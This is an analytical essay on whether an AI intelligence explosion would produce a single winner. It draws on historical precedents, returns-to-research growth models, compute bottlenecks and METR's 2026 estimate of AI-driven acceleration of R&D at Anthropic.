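- Each doubling of the economy now contains fewer generations, so a family or tribe with a head start has less time to outgrow the others. At 25 years per generation, a doubling took about 10,000 generations under hunting, 36 under farming and less than one under industry.
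- People have become better at learning from one another. A new idea can spread without its inventors' descendants having to replace everyone else.
- Economies have come to depend on one another over larger areas. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but, by Hanson's account, gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. Western Europe as a whole gained much more relative to outsiders.

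AI would probably reverse the first of these three causes. If AIs could copy themselves in an hour and the economy doubled every month, there would be about 700 generations of AIs in each doubling. Hanson conceded that this cause depends on generation times, and relied more on the other two. A reader commented under his post that the second might fail as well, because rivals can inspect a plough or a steam engine but can't easily inspect code that stays on its owner's server. Yudkowsky rejected the whole comparison. In an exchange that he and Hanson later published, he wrote that farming "sets too low a standard", and he thought the arrival of human brains was a better precedent.

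The reader's objection seems to me the more damaging to Hanson's argument, because it concerns what he thought had kept later transitions fairly equal.

### Jumps in single technologies

Growth figures for the whole world average over thousands of inventions, so a sudden leap in any one of them might not show up. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looks for such leaps in 38 trends, including bridge spans, book production and chess programs. It measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5, so the invention arrived 95 years early.

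The researchers counted a jump as substantial if it was worth at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, large if it was worth at least a hundred, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend. They found 88 substantial jumps, of which 39 were large, and 14 of those were also robust. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one of them. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is more like an upper limit than a typical rate.

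Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic of the ten events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) recounts that explosives improved over about a thousand years from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. Katja Grace, who led the project, listed features that might explain the leap: a newly discovered source of energy, an enormous budget, a chain reaction that needs a minimum amount of material, and the fact that scientists realised such a weapon was possible only when it was already well worth building. Advanced AI may also have an enormous budget and perhaps a similar threshold. It differs on the last feature, since many companies are already spending heavily to build it.

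People who expect a sudden leap can also cite the rate of progress after the jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. Grace thought this meant that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, though she called it a quick observation that needed checking.

Sceptics can point out that the jumps seldom occurred in the things people cared about most. They were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in its overall performance. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and its owners lost money on it for years. The Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles into the air, against about one mile for the previous record, but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. None of the ten events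 gave those behind it lasting power over everyone else.

The investigation found no jump of ten years or more in its two AI trends. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest, which the neural network AlexNet won by a wide margin in 2012. This is weaker evidence for smooth progress than it seems, because the contest had only two years of results before AlexNet and ten years is a very high threshold in a field that moves as fast as AI. A system three years ahead of the trend would fall well short of the threshold, but today it might be far more capable than any rival system.

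### Leads that ran out

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. American intelligence had thought 1953 was the most likely date. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the Soviet device was nearly a copy. The monopoly also gave the United States only limited power. It had about nine bombs at the end of 1946 and about 50 at the end of 1948, and the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin that year. Some Americans proposed a preventive war, but their government never started one.

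Britain had a longer lead in industry and also tried to guard it. Skilled artisans could not legally emigrate until 1824, and exports of machinery remained restricted until 1843. Samuel Slater left for America in 1789 anyway, having memorised how English spinning machines worked. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain made about 23% of the world's manufactured goods in 1880 and 14% in 1913, when the United States made 32%. Britain's lead helped it to rule nearly a quarter of the world's land, which shows that even a temporary lead can do harm. But it never gave Britain control over France, Germany or the United States.

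These two cases support Hanson's view that secrets leak and followers catch up. Defenders of a centralised intelligence explosion can answer that neither lead compounded, because bombs don't design better bombs and steam engines only slowly improved the making of steam engines.

How much this matters depends on what happens to the gap as growth speeds up. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows by only about 20% in four years. If it doubled every month, a follower four years behind would be 48 doublings behind, and the leader could probably do whatever it liked. But the gap might shrink in proportion to the doubling time, as Hanson supposed. A follower that stays a quarter of a doubling behind has about 84% of what the leader has, however fast both grow. We can't infer which to expect from the bomb or the steam engine, because growth didn't speed up nearly enough to test it.

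### The 2008 debate as a forecast

The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky is another kind of precedent, because it is now old enough for us to partly check its forecasts. In 2023 a blogger searched the roughly 700 pages that collect the debate and its sequels for predictions on which later events had provided strong evidence. For each one, the blogger asked whose view would have made what happened less surprising.

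| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which would come first, AI programs or computer copies of human brains? | AI programs | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Could AIs easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, once designs became standard | Hanson |
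| Would an improvement to one AI work in others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Did progress depend more on algorithms or on compute? | Algorithms | Compute and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |
| Would AI need the knowledge people had built up? | Much less than people think | Yes | Unclear |
| Would progress come from a few deep insights or many small ones? | A few | Many | Unclear, leaning to Hanson |

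The blogger concluded that Hanson had done a little better, but thought one could argue for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

Compute was a major reason for that verdict. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. But AlexNet succeeded largely because graphics chips let its creators train a much bigger network. Over the following years, the compute used for the largest training runs doubled about every six months.

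Large general models were harder to score. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, favoured his side because a simple design worked across many subjects, while Hanson had expected each subject to need separate training. The blogger searched the debate and couldn't find the argument Yudkowsky remembered making, but did find a related claim that an AI able to do biology research about as well as people would also be able to learn many other jobs. But developers trained GPT-4 on a significant fraction of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky's best counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned to play Go better than any human without studying any human games.

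Readers disputed several of the blogger's verdicts. One thought Yudkowsky was right about sharing, because companies mostly train each new model from scratch and throw away the old one. Others noted that two networks can usually be merged only if they share their early training. On compute, a reader argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips. Another thought the blogger had been too kind to Hanson, whose admiration for Cyc suggested that he would not have expected networks to learn so much from raw text. A more general complaint was that if people still can't agree who was right after fifteen years, the two men hadn't made real forecasts.

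Some of the verdicts look different now. Hanson's point about sharing became stronger in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models that had become much better at mathematics after training on the written-out reasoning of its larger model, R1. Yudkowsky's view on human knowledge also has more support, because DeepSeek trained a version of R1 to reason by trial and error, without human examples of reasoning. That support is only partial, because the model had first learned from a vast amount of human text. His claim about breadth has stronger support, because the systems that reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad were general language models. Models that run on a good laptop now match the original GPT-4 on many tests, so he was less wrong about the hardware needed to run a capable AI than about the hardware needed to create one.

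Hanson's points bear more on whether there will be a single winner than Yudkowsky's do. Whether AI is built by hand or by copying brains has little to do with who ends up with it, whereas improvements that carry over easily from one system to another help followers. The importance of compute makes it much harder for an AI in somebody's basement to overtake the world unnoticed, but it also limits the race to the few companies and governments that can afford it.

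### Which precedents to count

A natural way to turn precedents into a probability is to ask how often similar events ended with one winner, but it is hard to decide which events are similar. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem, and it arises even when forecasting growth alone. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves unclear whether a forecaster should rely on the very long-run acceleration in growth or the stagnation of recent decades.

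The choice matters even more for concentration. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate for someone who knows only the record. If something happened in *s* of *n* similar cases, the estimated probability that it happens in the next one is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). The table counts a case as a success if a small first group, or its descendants, took nearly everything.

| Cases admitted | Successes | Estimate for the next case |
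|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | 1 of 1 | 67% |
| Multicellular life and human evolution | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| Farming and industry | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| All four of these | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| The ten events behind AI Impacts' large, robust jumps | 0 of 10 | 8% |

These percentages show how little a handful of precedents can establish. Even a perfect record would need 18 cases to reach 95%, and no plausible list of precedents is that long. Sceptics can't use history to call a centralised explosion practically impossible either, since a record of 0 out of 10 still leaves 8%. The percentages are unreliable as forecasts because the cases differ too much from one another, and the count is generous to believers because the winners in evolution were lineages, not single actors.

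Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to reason from so few precedents. Hanson held that people nearly always overrate the details of the case in front of them and always find some reason to call it an exception, as investors did during the dotcom boom. He therefore preferred to rely on patterns that had already predicted successfully, and the blogger of 2023 thought this habit had served him well. Yudkowsky wanted to work out the causes of the patterns, and asked each side to state which rates of return on intelligence the historical record would rule out. Only his approach could justify near-certainty from so few cases, because someone who understands a mechanism well enough doesn't need a long record. Fermi needed only one reactor, but he had already measured how neutrons behave in uranium. The corresponding measurements for AI have barely begun.

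## Growth models and estimates of their parameters

AI researchers have a counterpart to Fermi's k, called the returns to research, or r. It is the percentage gain in software efficiency from a 1% increase in cumulative research effort, and nobody has measured it well. Software efficiency is higher when an AI system needs less compute for a given result. If this year's methods can train a model as good as last year's with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. The economist Charles Jones devised the equation behind r in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies.

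### The condition for acceleration

Call software efficiency A and research labour L. In Jones's model,

change in A per month = k × A^(1 − b) × L^c

where k is a constant. The exponent c measures how much extra labour helps. One would expect it to be below 1, because people who work on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, a fourfold rise in A halves the percentage growth that the same staff can achieve.

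While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AIs do all of it, L depends on A. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, distinguish two ways this could work. Better software may make AIs cheaper to run, so that a doubling of A lets the same hardware run twice as many. Or it may make training more efficient, which gives the developer more capable AIs instead of more of them. For that case they assume that a doubling of A is worth twice as many researchers, and admit that the assumption is questionable. Either way L grows in proportion to A, so we can put A in its place and combine the exponents:

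change in A per month = k × A^(1 − b + c)

The constant k has a new value here. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(c − b). This rate rises with A only if c is larger than b, or equivalently, if r = c/b is above 1.

Suppose b is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(b − c) times as long as the one before.

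| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.072 times as long | 11 months | 84 months | No limit |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 60 months | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.933 times as long | 3 months | 45 months | About 90 months |
| 1.9 | 0.732 times as long | 11 days | 21 months | About 22 months |

Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take seven years at an r of 0.8 and just under four at 1.2. Crossing the threshold therefore matters much less over a few years than it appears to from the last column. At 1.2, software efficiency would still take three months to double after nearly four years of full automation. Growth that most people would call an explosion requires an r well above 1, or a larger b with the same r.

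The threshold also leaves out the initial size of the AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 of them to do one researcher's daily work. At that rate, the hardware could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands employed by the leading companies. This assumes that expert-level AIs would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems.

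Suppose the workforce grew a thousandfold overnight, with c at 0.4 and b at 0.5, so that r is 0.8. Research would immediately speed up about sixteenfold, then slow by about 7% with each doubling. The first eight doublings would take about four months, instead of four years at six months each. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion, but in this example years of progress could fit into months without it. In practice, automation will probably arrive in stages, which would spread out the jump, and the hardware for experiments wouldn't grow a thousandfold along with the workforce.

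### Why growth never becomes infinite

At an r of 1.9, the equation fits infinitely many doublings into 22 months, which no real process can do. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, observed that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. They would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The equation doesn't limit how much research can happen in parallel. Economists also developed it for economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and they haven't tested it on anything close to a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude.

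The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives a more general reason in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. If this time can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite gain, so the total is finite, however fast the gains grow. Growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

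We can add such a minimum to the worked case with an r of 1.9 by assuming that each round of improvement doubles software efficiency and takes at least a month. The first six rounds take 19 months, and after that efficiency doubles monthly. At month 22, when the original equation gives infinity, software is about 500 times as efficient as at the start. Progress stays six times as fast as it was at the start, which is still enough to fit several years of advances into one.

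Ord considers it quite plausible that progress starts at its human pace, speeds up as AIs shorten the loop, continues for a while at a fast but steady rate, and then levels off. It might level off only at the limits set by the physics of computation, or much earlier, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data. He also warns that, outside the simple equation, nobody can tell from returns over a finite period whether a process will explode. Even a perfect record of AI progress to date would therefore not settle the question.

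### Estimates from past research

If efficiency has been growing at a steady percentage rate, r is that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. For computer chips, research effort doubled just over four times while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5, far above 1. Thorstad took his figure for the fall in chip research productivity from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020), which also found falling research productivity in agriculture and drug development.

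Chips are therefore a poor precedent for the view that diminishing returns rule out an explosion. They are not a good precedent for an explosion either, because Bloom and colleagues measured effort in dollars, which buy equipment as well as labour, and Chan and colleagues point out that r must be lower when only labour grows.

The data on software are poorer. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho developed methods for estimating r in a 2024 survey, *Estimating idea production*. Chess programs have decades of ratings, which give a full history of progress, but most areas of AI offer only an average growth rate. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) thought that r might well be above 1, though the evidence was mixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite both works for the finding that past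 software progress would not have kept accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers. This means that b is above zero, but it leaves open whether a growing workforce of AIs could keep progress accelerating.

Ho and Whitfill applied the 2024 method to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, and the intervals for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. Taken at face value, the language model result implies a probability above 95% that r exceeds 1 in the field that matters most, which supports high confidence more directly than any other estimate of r.

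Its authors trust it much less than that. Papers on language models leave out work in neighbouring fields, such as the "residual connections" that the designers of modern language models took from computer vision. The method uses one average rate of software progress and assumes that the rate was constant. The fitted values of c are also suspiciously high. They average 1.4, which implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output.

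Ho and Whitfill then tried a different measure of effort, OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold, and software efficiency tripled. If compute is given two-thirds of the weight, r is about 0.96, roughly half the central estimate from papers.

The remaining errors could bias estimates of r in either direction. Past gains came while hardware was growing fast, so some gains credited to software may have come from hardware, in which case the true r is lower. But academic research, which the OpenAI figures leave out, has probably grown more slowly than research inside companies, and counting it would raise r. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training run. And one brilliant AI may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, in which case gains in capability add more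 to the workforce than the model assumes.

Chan and colleagues calculated what Ho and Whitfill's averages would mean if they held. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. The same equation gives infinite efficiency less than two months later, so it must fail at some point, but nobody knows whether that would happen before or after the tenfold speed-up.

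### Compute as a bottleneck

All these figures for r assume that research effort grows as fast as the number of AI researchers. But researchers test their ideas by training models, and a thousand times as many researchers with the same chips can't run a thousand times as many experiments.

Ho and Whitfill made a simple allowance for this by assuming that extra labour still helps when hardware stays fixed, but that labour accounts for only a third of research effort, in line with their estimate of OpenAI's spending. Acceleration then sustains itself only if a third of r exceeds 1. Their central estimates fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and even the top of the range for language models falls to 1.07, so under this assumption the best evidence for self-sustaining acceleration becomes evidence against it.

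Whether the assumption is right depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If the two are good substitutes, AIs could reason more carefully about each idea and test fewer of them. If thinking and experiments are strong complements, a shortage of chips for experiments would soon limit how much additional AIs could contribute.

In 2025 Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out whether labour and compute were substitutes or complements by studying how AI companies used them as their relative prices changed. Ho and Whitfill report that the answer depended on what counted as an experiment. Labour and compute were substitutes when the analysis treated all compute alike, but very strong complements when it accounted for experiments that must be close to the size of the largest current models.

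The answer can reverse because the largest training runs have grown faster than the stock of AI chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 4 to 5 times a year for training runs and about 3.3 times a year for the world's stock of chips. At those rates, ordinary experiments have become far more plentiful, but the number of full-sized experiments that the same chips could run has fallen every year.

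If labour and compute are strong complements, better software can't sustain an explosion, whatever the value of r. More efficient training doesn't remove this obstacle by itself, because the largest models that a given budget can train also grow, and the experiments must grow with them. Anyone who gives strong complementarity more than a 5% chance can't be 95% sure that software alone would keep accelerating.

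They could still expect a large temporary speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a standard formula in which a parameter, ρ, measures how well labour can replace compute. With ρ at −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. But the result depends heavily on ρ. If labour and compute have equal weight, the maximum speed-up is about 1,000 times at −0.1 and only 4 times at −0.5. The post quotes Epoch as saying it knows of no good estimate of ρ.

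The history of particular inventions provides more direct evidence. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, examined whether rapid advances in algorithms alone could raise AI capabilities as fast as some scenarios assume, and found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and validate. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. If most important ideas are like that, AIs with a fixed stock of chips might devise many clever methods that they can't test or use.

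However, the problem may be smaller than history suggests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected to do them. A company short of chips would have reason to look for methods that work in small runs, as university laboratories already do. Researchers can also predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AIs might get better at this. Ho and Whitfill propose settling the matter by randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

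### Hard tasks, data and waiting

AIs may also automate most of the work and leave a few tasks to people. If a tenth of the work stays slow, the maximum speedup is tenfold, but this cap rises as automation spreads. It doubles to twentyfold if the slow part shrinks to a twentieth, and doubles again at a fortieth. A model by Davidson and three economists, which Chan and colleagues cite, gives a similar result for software and hardware together. If both were automated fast enough, an explosion could in principle occur despite the remaining bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate or how much they would delay the rest.

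Data could also run short. According to the review by Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around this shortage by letting models attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. The same approach suits AI research, because a program can measure whether a change made training faster. In biology, feedback requires slow and expensive laboratory work. A data shortage is therefore more likely to limit what AIs can do in fields such as biology than their ability to improve software.

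A large training run can last three months or more, and even a large number of AI researchers can't test the next model until it has been trained. They could keep improving the existing model in the meantime, or use more efficient methods to shorten the run, but nobody knows how much either would help. If each new generation still needed a month of training, there could be at most twelve generations a year, and an intelligence explosion would be possible only if each one brought a large improvement.

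### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoided the need to predict a fully automated future by asking what today's partly automated research would need. Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It multiplies three quantities:

- how much software efficiency rises with research effort;
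- how much the ECI score rises with software efficiency;
- how much research effort rises with the ECI score.

For the first, they used a value of 1, because software efficiency and the main research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. For the second, Epoch's data imply that one more ECI point requires about 15% more software efficiency. The loop then sustains itself if each point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Below that, each gain in capability adds too little research to produce another gain of the same size.

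The third quantity is the least known. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive. If the 16 points account for all of that gain, each point raised productivity by about 9%. A gain of 15% per point would have made the engineers roughly ten times as productive.

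Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining itself over this period, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even an accurate figure would overstate the effect on research as a whole, since labour is only one of its inputs. OpenAI reports that the share of research compute used for coding by its AIs grew a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that research inputs have recently grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold.

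With other reasonable choices, the gain per point could reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast software efficiency improves, and use threefold a year. With 2.5-fold a year the threshold would be about 18%, but with tenfold, the highest estimate listed, it would be about 7%, which is below 9%. The average also doesn't show whether the gain per point changed over the period. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those was worth about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the returns to be rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

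This result is decent evidence that the loop was, on average, too weak for an intelligence explosion between early 2025 and mid-2026, but poor evidence of how far away the threshold is now. Someone who is nearly certain of an intelligence explosion can accept the whole calculation and reply that the loop only has to keep getting stronger.

The software calculation also leaves out revenue. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could push progress over the threshold even if the software loop fell short. It is slower, because companies have to build chip factories and power stations, and it can run into opposition. Local resistance in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Many people who expect an eventual explosion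 rely on some combination of the two loops, so an r below 1 for software alone wouldn't refute their view.

### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

A loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. AI will probably help with some parts of model development much more than with others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AIs can improve only one of them. Progress may accelerate sharply while they improve it. But even if they make that step a thousand times as efficient, the whole process becomes just under twice as efficient, and the spurt ends unless AIs learn to improve the other step.

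Some improvements also have low ceilings. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already achieves half of its maximum efficiency, that efficiency can at most double. The arithmetic is similar to that of Thorstad's bottlenecks, but for forecasting it means that an observer in the middle of a spurt could correctly measure a loop strength above 1 and still be wrong to predict an explosion.

An experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, suggests how a spurt might end. The results, published in July 2026, compare attempts by AI agents and people to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found speed-ups cheaply at first, but their progress had roughly levelled off by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human effort cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run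 on one task, so it shows only that this pattern can occur.

Progress might also accelerate in only a narrow set of abilities. AIs learn fastest where answers are easy to check, as in programming, mathematics and the tuning of algorithms. The software loop depends on these same abilities. AI could therefore become extraordinarily good at improving AI software while its judgement in business, politics or laboratory science improved no faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration across all abilities.

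A narrow acceleration could turn into a broad one. For example, a system that was only trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to make AIs learn new jobs from a few examples. Without such a discovery, the scores that developers watch could rise sharply with little effect on the rest of the world. In an extreme case that Ord gives, the average time a system works before making a mistake goes to infinity, which only means that the system no longer makes mistakes on that kind of task.

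### How large an explosion could be

The size of an explosion depends on how much better software can get before it approaches its limits. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden assumed that, once AI can fully automate AI research, software could still become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient. They equated this with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate, because software and hardware improvements together have been worth about a factor of ten a year.

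Six years is roughly the time between GPT-3 and GPT-6, so even the low end would be a very large change if it happened in months. The tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculated requires software only about 370 times as efficient as at the start, well below the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range. If that range is about right, software limits would not prevent an explosion from starting.

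Davidson and Houlden chose a range for each uncertain quantity in their model and treated every doubling within it as equally likely. They then ran the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. This is a sensible way to find out what their uncertainty implies, but the result can't be more reliable than the ranges, which are judgements about technology that doesn't exist.

Chan and colleagues review most of this evidence and describe a software-driven explosion as a coherent possibility consistent with it. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They believe that AI could fully automate AI research within a few years and that the stakes call for urgent preparation. They don't say how likely an explosion is, and they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. There is hardly any data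 for or against several of the obstacles they list, including slow training runs and tasks that resist automation.

### Whose efficiency the models measure

None of these conditions determines who keeps the gains. A stands for software efficiency, and the equation has no term for rivals, secrets or chip ownership. It would apply equally to one company's private research and to a whole industry that shares its results.

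Most of these estimates come from settings where researchers shared their work. Ho and Whitfill got their highest values of r by comparing the progress of whole fields with all the papers published in them. Even their estimate for OpenAI alone is for a company that was drawing on outside research. A project would lose the benefit of outside research if it and others all kept their discoveries secret, though it might not need that research if it had millions of AI researchers of its own.

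Acceleration would increase any lead a company already had, but the size of that initial lead depends on facts about the companies that estimates of r don't include.

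## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Estimates of r come mostly from years when people did nearly all the research. AI systems now do much of the work inside the leading companies, so outsiders can look for acceleration directly. The most thorough attempt so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which the non-profit METR published on 5 November 2026.

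### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI for the work. The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic progress, figures on training compute and headcount, and internal surveys. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

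Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. The team said it would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of a benchmark index called the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

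METR's estimate depends partly on models that the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company's technical report on a released model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

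The newer models also make it less likely that the acceleration was a single jump. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in spring 2026, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the company might just have trained an unusually large model, in which case progress could soon slow down again. That explanation is less plausible now that several strong models have followed.

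### How firm the doubling is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models to include. An index like AECI also has to place easy and hard tests on one scale, and a different assumption about how difficulty is distributed changes the size of the gaps between models. METR tried several such assumptions and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, Anthropic would have made about 13 months of progress in a year, which hardly anyone would call an acceleration, and at 2.9 it would have made nearly three years of progress.

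*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR said the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow during the baseline period before late 2025, part of the later rise is a return to normal. But there are also reasons to think METR's figure is too low. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprinted in German, METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, and notes that AECI has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

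Readers can't settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had submitted about 100 pages. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might be "a roadmap for others to go faster". He also said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

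METR wrote that the public must therefore rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. Nothing suggests that METR exaggerated, but it said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even someone who trusts METR completely should therefore treat the doubling as a well-informed estimate with a wide margin of error.

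### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have made research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a little less than the doubling in overall pace.

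Anthropic staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI. One researcher METR interviewed said that trying out an idea used to take a day or two of coding, so researchers skipped some experiments, but that with AI's help they now test far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Both may be right about their own parts of the company.

The AIs mostly act as assistants. METR found that they can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it was not confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

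### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents. Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores quality.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher achieves. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with it. In a simple formula where coding has a weight of one-third and everything else two-thirds, an eightfold rise in code doubles research output, since the cube root of eight is two. If half the code is padding, the useful rise is fourfold and output grows by only about 60%.

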